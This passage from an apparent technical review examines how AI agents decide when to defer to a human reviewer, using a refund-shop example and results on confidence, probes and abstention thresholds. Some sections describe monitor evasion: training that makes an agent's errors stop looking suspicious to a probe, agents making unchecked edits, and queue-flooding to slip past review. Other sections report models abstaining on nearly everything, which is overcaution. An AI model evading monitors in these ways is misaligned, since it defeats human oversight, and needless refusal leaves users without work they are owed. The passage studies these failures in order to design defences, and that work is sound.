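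*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports more favourable evidence that stated confidence stayed fairly stable under rewording. Average robustness scores were 0.986 for rewording the request for an answer and 0.913 for rewording the request for confidence. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable, which may explain part of the difference from Ghosh and colleagues' results, since they tested only small models. They also changed the whole response format, a bigger change than rewording.

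Deliberate attacks can lower confidence as well. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks cut average stated confidence by up to 30%, enough to send a request at 0.95 to the clerk. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), persuasion over several turns progressively lowered a model's confidence before it changed its answer. An operator could treat such a fall as a warning and call in a person before the agent gives in to the persuasion. But asking for a confidence score also changed how well models resisted persuasion. On one dataset, it lowered a Qwen model's resistance by 67 percentage points and raised a small Llama model's by 38.

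### What training does to the signal

Training can weaken a signal even when nobody is trying to defeat it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe fitted to a model before it was trained with rewards for writing code. The probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training. Refitting the probe at each stage recovered about half of that loss, for a final score of 0.792. Some simple probes also became less useful during training in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026).

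Further training can make a probe's original cutoff unreliable even when the probe still ranks cases well. *Honesty Is a Race* applied a probe from the original model to later versions that had learned in training to bluff on problems with no derivable answer. In ten such runs, the probe still separated derivable from underivable problems with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its average score on underivable problems was now positive, which at the original cutoff meant "derivable". An operator could still use the probe after recalibrating it, but would miss many of the cases that needed a person if they kept the original cutoff.

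The pressure is greater if the reward depends on the signal itself. Suppose the shop trains its agent with a penalty for every decision that the probe flags. Before training, the agent gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong and the probe flags 80 of those errors. Afterwards, the probe flags only 20. Leaving false alarms aside, this could mean that the agent now makes 25 mistakes and the probe still catches four in five, or that the agent still makes 100 but its activations no longer look suspicious.

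A random check can distinguish the two cases. If the clerk reviews 100 of the 980 unflagged decisions, they will find on average about 0.5 mistakes in the first case and 8 in the second. The check costs 500, and it works because the agent's training had no influence over which decisions the clerk would pick.

Training the agent can also affect a separate rejector whose weights never change, because the rejector judges what the agent produces. If the reward penalizes each deferral, training favours whatever actions the rejector lets through, whether or not they are right. Agents can also end up taking unchecked actions without intending to evade review. In Ji and colleagues' tests, a missing tool led agents to make edits that the classifier does not check. Retraining the rejector on recent cases helps only if the record includes mistakes that it let through. If the shop learns the right answer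 only for requests that the clerk reviewed, those mistakes never enter the record.

### When separation helps

A separate rejector is harder to manipulate than the agent's own judgement if the people who gain from a wrong decision can't write its inputs. The refund shop could base its rule on the purchase date, the price and the customer's previous refunds, all taken from its own records. A false claim in the message can't change those records. But the rule would miss anything that only the message reveals, such as that the customer isn't sure which item to return.

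The deferral signal should also stay out of the agent's training. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model with a probe's score as the reward but takes the activations from a frozen copy, so the model can still raise its reward by changing its output but not by shifting its own activations. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses different probes to detect errors and to grade corrections during training. A refund shop could likewise use separate probes for deferral and for reward, though it would still need to refit the deferral probe as the agent changed.

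An operator can check a deferral rule for damage by testing it on a fixed set of cases. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), which studies image generators that grade their own output, uses 300 prompts, each paired with one good and one bad result. The researchers built the set before training and never used it for rewards, so if the grader gets worse at ranking the good results above the bad ones, the grader itself has changed. The shop could save 300 old requests with known answers and run its deferral rule on them after every update.

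Separating the deferral rule from the agent protects less against forced deferral, because a customer can still flood the clerk with requests that the rule correctly flags as doubtful. Limiting reviews per customer would help, but the shop also has to decide what happens when the queue is full. If the agent decides the remaining requests itself, anyone who can fill the queue can get later requests past review. Holding those requests until the clerk has time makes customers wait, but it keeps the doubtful ones from going through unchecked.

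## Who sets the threshold, and does the model follow it?

The refund shop's threshold of 0.875 comes from two costs, 5 for a review and 40 for a wrong refund. The shop knows these costs and the developer of its model doesn't, so the shop needs to be able to change the threshold and have the agent follow the change. Both depend on where in the system the threshold is.

| Place | Who can change it | How quickly | What an auditor can inspect |
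|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, or an operator who can fine-tune the model | After a training run and new tests | The training reward and the results of tests, but no number inside the model |
| Prompt | The operator, and in part any user whose text reaches the model | At the next request | The wording, but not whether the model applied it |
| Rule outside the model | Whoever controls the code, usually the operator | At the next request | The cutoff, and the score and outcome of every case |

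### Thresholds that nobody chose

If a developer doesn't choose a confidence threshold for answering, training sets one as a by-product. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's guidance for its models only ranks the outcomes: a correct answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1.

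DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the implicit escalation thresholds of eight models. Each scenario concerned a hotel booking, a loan application, a Wikipedia comment or a choice between two films, and gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction and then, in a second turn, chose to act on it or escalate to a person. The prompt did not mention costs. The researchers fitted a straight line to the escalation rates and used it to estimate each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

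The last column below shows how many times as bad as a review a mistake would have to be for each threshold to be right under Chow's rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
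| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. At the shop, a mistake costs 40 and a review costs 5. GPT-5-mini would decide a refund request itself when its decision had a 60% chance of being right, although the expected cost of deciding is 16.

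The two GPT-5 models' thresholds differ by 38 points, so a company that switched from one to the other would get a very different deferral policy without editing a rule. The larger model had the lower threshold in the GPT-5 pair and the higher one in the Qwen pair, so model size does not reliably predict the threshold. The thresholds are approximate because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. The GPT-5 models were also compared on slightly different tasks, because a content filter kept GPT-5-mini out of the film task.

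A model's threshold alone doesn't show how often it will escalate, because that also depends on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. Mixtral 8x7B had a very high threshold but estimated its accuracy at 97% on average, when the models' actual averages were between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one set of loan cases and 27 points too high on one set of comments. An operator would have to measure both the threshold and the self-estimate for each kind of task, and measure them again after each change of model.

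### Telling the model what a mistake costs

An operator can move the threshold most easily by stating the costs in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong decision cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the best threshold 75%, and counted how often each model chose the lower-cost option.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
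| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both the costs and more reasoning before it improved much. GPT-5-mini improved with either one, but it always does some reasoning, which may explain why the costs alone helped. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

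In this experiment the prompt also contained the accuracy figure, so the model only had to compare it with the costs. Models have done much worse when they also had to judge their own chance of being right. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions where a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a stated penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points. By the formula given earlier, a model facing a penalty of λ should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.50 for a penalty of 1 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

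The models' abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence didn't change either, as it shouldn't, because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. Telling the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. Their decisions mostly agreed with their stated confidence at penalties up to 5, but agreement fell sharply at penalties of 10 or more. This fits the earlier coding-contract experiment, in which models acted sensibly on their own estimates when the penalty for a mistake equaled the reward for a success. The models seem to have a workable threshold that doesn't change with the stakes.

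Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found much the same in 11 frontier models. On 1,273 medical exam questions with five penalty settings, no model abstained in any of about 70,000 responses. A model that answered 94% of questions correctly would average −5.06 points per question at a penalty of 100, while abstaining on every question would score 0. Some models did abstain on graduate-level science questions, which were harder for them. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Models tuned for reasoning did no better than the others.

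Kalai and colleagues offer more hopeful evidence. They propose that tests state their scoring rule in the prompt, because most tests give no credit for abstaining and so reward guessing. A model that did well at every stated penalty for wrong answers would show what they call controllable abstention, and operators could then set the threshold in words. The researchers state the rule as an equivalent reward for abstaining. The shop's cutoff of 0.875 corresponds to 0.875 points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

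*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports results for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on short factual questions. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not by enough, and at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below a policy of always abstaining. The different results may come from the models, the questions or the wording of the prompts. Kalai and colleagues' prompt states the cutoff, while the penalty prompts leave the model to calculate it.

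### Abstaining more without following the threshold

Moon tested whether an operator can take a rise in abstention as proof that a model is following the stated threshold. The 12 main test models were four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of training. They answered trivia questions under a rule that used Kalai and colleagues' wording and told them to abstain below a given probability of being correct.

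With a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only the answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention therefore depended almost entirely on the line offering it as a reply, rather than on the threshold.

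High abstention by OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, may have been partly justified. With the added line, it declined 483 of 500 questions whatever the threshold, and when forced to answer them, it was right only 32% of the time. Abstention was already 93% at a threshold of 0.5, which left little room for an increase. But four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the same line changed their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points as the threshold varied.

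Without the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it. On up to 40% of questions, one model's decisions could not have come from any fixed estimate of its chance of being right. In the shop, such an agent would ask the clerk when told to be 50% sure and pay the refund when told to be 90% sure. Moon's design can't rule out that the threshold wording shifted the model's estimate, but an operator would have the same problem either way.

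Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right and asked them to give that answer or abstain. A model that applied the threshold exactly would score 1 on Moon's measure of responsiveness, and one that ignored it would score 0. The 12 models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention rate on real questions still changed by only about 3 points. The test read each model's choice from a single letter, which left no room for reasoning, so the poor result is consistent with the gains from reasoning in the escalation experiment.

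Small changes in wording had large effects on abstention. With the threshold fixed at 0.75, abstention ranged from 10% to 35% depending on how the prompt phrased the same rule. A request for a short reply lowered it to 9%. When the prompt gave no threshold but allowed the model to say "I don't know", the model abstained 55% of the time. An operator may therefore change the deferral rate more by editing the prompt's tone than by editing the threshold, and a customer who asks for a brief answer may change it too.

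### Training a model for one penalty

A developer can train the threshold into the model if prompts don't move it reliably. *Honesty over Accuracy* turns the scoring from the prompt tests into a training reward, with a penalty of λ for a wrong answer, and trains a separate model for each λ. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* fixes the penalty at 1 and varies the reward for abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues show that the two methods are equivalent. A reward of r for abstaining sets the cutoff at (1 + r)/2, so the rewards tested in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, from −0.95 to 0.3, cover cutoffs from 0.025 to 0.65. The shop would need a reward of 0.75, which is above that range.

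Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on hard competition maths problems, with a penalty λ for wrong answers. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34.4%. They also trained a model to state calibrated confidence and applied an outside cutoff of λ/(1 + λ) to that confidence. The two approaches did equally well when λ was 0. At every other penalty, the models trained with that penalty scored higher, and their advantage was largest at high penalties. The researchers suggest one possible reason is that a model trained with a penalty can learn when it is worth continuing to search for a solution, whereas a cutoff applies only to the answer the search produced.

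This is the strongest evidence in favour of leaving the threshold in the weights, but it comes from one small model, and the researchers chose the best version of each model using the same problems on which they report results. Training with some penalty clearly helped, but matching the penalty closely seems to add little. At the shop's prices, 1,000 such decisions would cost about 4,560 with the λ = 0 model, 2,810 with the λ = 1 model and 2,820 with the λ = 10 model, counting every response that was neither right nor wrong as a review.

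The method is also slow to adapt when prices change. If the clerk's time doubles in price, the right penalty falls from 7 to 3, and the shop has to train another model. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained only at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better, which suggests that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training.

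Chaining the specialists gives the operator back some control. The most cautious model answers first, and whenever a model abstains, the question passes to a less cautious one. With all five models, the chain got 9.96% of the maths problems wrong and abstained on almost none. When it stopped before the λ = 0 model, it got 6.86% wrong and abstained on 4.6%. The operator can choose the stopping point in code, without retraining, but has only five settings.

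The penalty in the reward also shows only when the developer intends the model to abstain. On a set of logic puzzles, the λ = 10 model abstained on 97% of the easy ones after 80 training steps and on about 10% after 300. The λ = 20 model ended up abstaining on everything, a collapse like the one described earlier for reinforcement learning with an abstention option. An auditor who read only the reward would miss both the change during training and the collapse.

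### Teaching a model to read the threshold

Training could also teach a model to apply whatever cutoff the prompt states. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples in which the response gets the error rate from the accuracy figure in the prompt, multiplies it by the cost ratio and escalates if the result is above 1. The training used three of the four tasks and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The model then made the right choice essentially every time, including on the film task, which was left out of training.

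Without the accuracy figure, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model invented a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from there. At a cost ratio of 50 the invented figure seldom matters, because the cutoff is 98% and nearly everything should go to a person. At a ratio of 4 the cutoff is 75%, and the share of correct decisions fell to between 48% and 68%. Fine-tuning had taught the model the arithmetic but had not improved its poor estimate of its own accuracy. An operator with a reliable accuracy figure could do the same arithmetic in one line of code.

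Moon tested the harder case, in which the model isn't given a probability. The training examples for OLMo 3 covered two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9, and showed the model answering only when a recalibrated estimate of its accuracy exceeded the threshold. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold absent from training, although a lower threshold should never lead to fewer answers. With four thresholds in training, the share fell steadily from 64% at 0.3 to 5% at 0.75, as it should. At 0.75, however, the model still did no better than always abstaining. A Qwen model of similar size did better at that threshold with only two thresholds in training, so the failure may be specific to OLMo 3.

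The learned caution failed in both versions when the request "Keep your reply to a few words" came before the question. At a threshold of 0.75, the model trained on two thresholds went from answering 1% of questions to over 93%. The version trained on four thresholds also answered 93%. Even if a developer had trained and tested this threshold carefully, an ordinary user who asked for a short reply would have removed it without meaning to.

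### How well an outside threshold works

Unlike these methods, an outside rule guarantees that raising the threshold will not increase the share of cases the model handles itself, because the rule compares the same scores with a higher number. Moon tested such a rule by taking the models' best guess on each question and asking them for P(True), the probability that the guess was right. Moon recalibrated P(True) on questions with known answers, and the system gave the guess only if the recalibrated probability exceeded the threshold.

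| Threshold | Answered with the outside rule | Answered with the "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 8% |

Moon scored both methods with the stated rule, under which always abstaining earns a value equal to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the outside rule scored higher for all 12 models, by 0.067 on average. At 0.75 the difference was 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero, and at 0.9 both methods scored within 0.01 of always abstaining. An outside rule lets the operator control how much the model handles, but the value of what it handles depends on the score.

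The recalibration had used questions from the same two sets as the test. When Moon recalibrated on one set, TriviaQA, and applied the rule to the other, PopQA, the rule answered 29% of questions at 0.75 and scored below always abstaining and 0.071 below the simple "I abstain" line. In the opposite direction, the rule was too cautious but did no harm. The rule probably failed on PopQA because the same P(True) meant a lower chance of being right there, as the set includes many obscure subjects. A shop that calibrated its cutoff on electronics and then began selling antiques could have the same problem, even with the correct 0.875 in its configuration file.

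Recalibration also takes labelled cases. With 100 labelled questions, the rule for OLMo 3 did worse than always abstaining at the 0.75 threshold. It did better than always abstaining with 200, and slightly better again with all 2,540. Two hundred labels at 5 each would cost the shop 1,000. Without recalibration, the raw P(True) led to an average score of 0.65 at the 0.75 threshold, below the 0.75 earned by always abstaining.

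Wang and colleagues applied an outside cutoff to the models' stated confidence, without recalibrating it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more, but all ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering. The models were wrong so often that answering fewer questions at random would also have raised their scores, so the gain is weak evidence that stated confidence picked the right questions to decline. It does show that the models' own decisions about when to answer were worse than a crude rule based on their stated confidence.

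These results narrow the apparent conflict with Mohamadi and colleagues, whose trained models beat an outside threshold at high penalties. There the cutoff is 0.9 or more, which requires a score that is accurate near its upper end. Moon's outside rule was clearly useful at 0.5 but added little at 0.9. If a mistake is only a few times as bad as a review, an operator can probably rely on an outside cutoff with a recalibrated score. If it is ten or more times as bad, combining an outside cutoff with a model trained for caution looks more promising, though none of these studies tested that combination.

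### A learned "undecided" answer

A small classifier from 2026 divides control between the weights and the operator. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a model of the older BERT type to output probabilities for three labels: YES, NO and TBD, which stands for too little evidence to decide. The training data marked some cases as TBD, so the model learned what insufficient evidence looks like. An outside rule with a cutoff for each label then decides what happens:

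- If at least one label reaches its cutoff, the system follows the label with the highest probability.
- If none does, the system treats the case as TBD and sends it for review.

Suppose the refund request gets 0.55 for YES, 0.10 for NO and 0.35 for TBD. The shop pays if the cutoffs are 0.5, but the request goes to the clerk if they are 0.875. The operator can change the cutoffs without retraining the model. Chandrasekaran recommends logging the model version, the probabilities, the cutoffs and the final decision for each case. An auditor could then replay a past decision under the old cutoffs or proposed new ones.

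Now suppose a request gets 0.40 for YES, 0.15 for NO and 0.45 for TBD. However low the operator sets the cutoffs, TBD is still the highest label and the request goes to the clerk. Under the rule as Chandrasekaran defines it, lowering the cutoffs therefore cannot reduce deferrals below the share of cases where the model chooses TBD, which was 31.6% on the test data. An operator could still reduce them further by rewriting the rule to ignore TBD.

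Of 14,064 test cases with too little evidence, the model labelled 1,729 as YES and 1,143 as NO, so it would have acted on one in five. Its average confidence in the mistaken YES labels was 0.74, so a high cutoff would catch many of them and a cutoff of 0.5 would not. The test data consist mainly of sentence pairs from public language-inference collections, in which one sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open the other. They contain no real approvals and no record of how well a reviewer would have done, so the label marks missing evidence without accounting for whether a reviewer could do better. The study has a single author, who works for the company that built the model.

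### When the operator sets it too low

An operator who can change the cutoff in a minute can just as quickly set it to the wrong value. Setting it too high and setting it too low do different amounts of harm. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests, the agent's chances of being right on them are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and its estimates of those chances are exact.

| Cutoff | Requests sent to the clerk | Total cost |
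|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.875 | 750 | 4,375 |
| 0.95 | 900 | 4,600 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Asking about everything loses 625 more than the best cutoff, and asking about nothing loses 5,625 more. A cutoff that is too high adds an expected loss of at most 5 per request, while one that is too low can add 15 on a request the model has an even chance of getting right. This assumes the clerk stays accurate over 1,000 reviews. If the workload caused mistakes, high cutoffs would be less attractive.

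Operators still have reasons to lower the threshold. They see the cost of reviews in the payroll every month, but many wrong decisions go unnoticed because nobody reviewed them. The operator may also bear only part of the loss from a wrong decision. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the shop 10 and the customer 30. Counting only its own loss, the shop would correctly calculate a cutoff of 0.5, which is too low when the customer's loss is included. It would then refuse a request without review when the refusal has an 80% chance of being right, which on average saves the shop 3 and costs the customer 6.

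Moving the threshold into the weights would prevent this, but then the developer could set it wrong instead of the operator. A single built-in threshold can't suit both a shop where one mistake is as bad as eight reviews and a film recommender where one mistake is as bad as two. The developer also doesn't know how bad a mistake is for each operator, and the eight measured thresholds suggest that no developer chose them with such tradeoffs in mind.

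A better compromise is for the developer or a regulator to set a floor, a minimum that the operator may raise but not lower, for the actions that do the most harm to outsiders. Products already contain limits of this kind. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, suspends advance approvals broad enough to permit almost any command. A floor works only if it is in code that the operator can't edit, or if someone checks the logs. A floor stated in a prompt would be subject to the wording effects that Moon found.

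The operator could also choose an error budget and let the certified procedure described earlier find the cutoff. A manager or an auditor can judge a budget of 5% wrong decisions more easily than a score cutoff of 0.93. A careless operator can still choose a budget of 30%, but the log will record that choice in terms a customer could understand.
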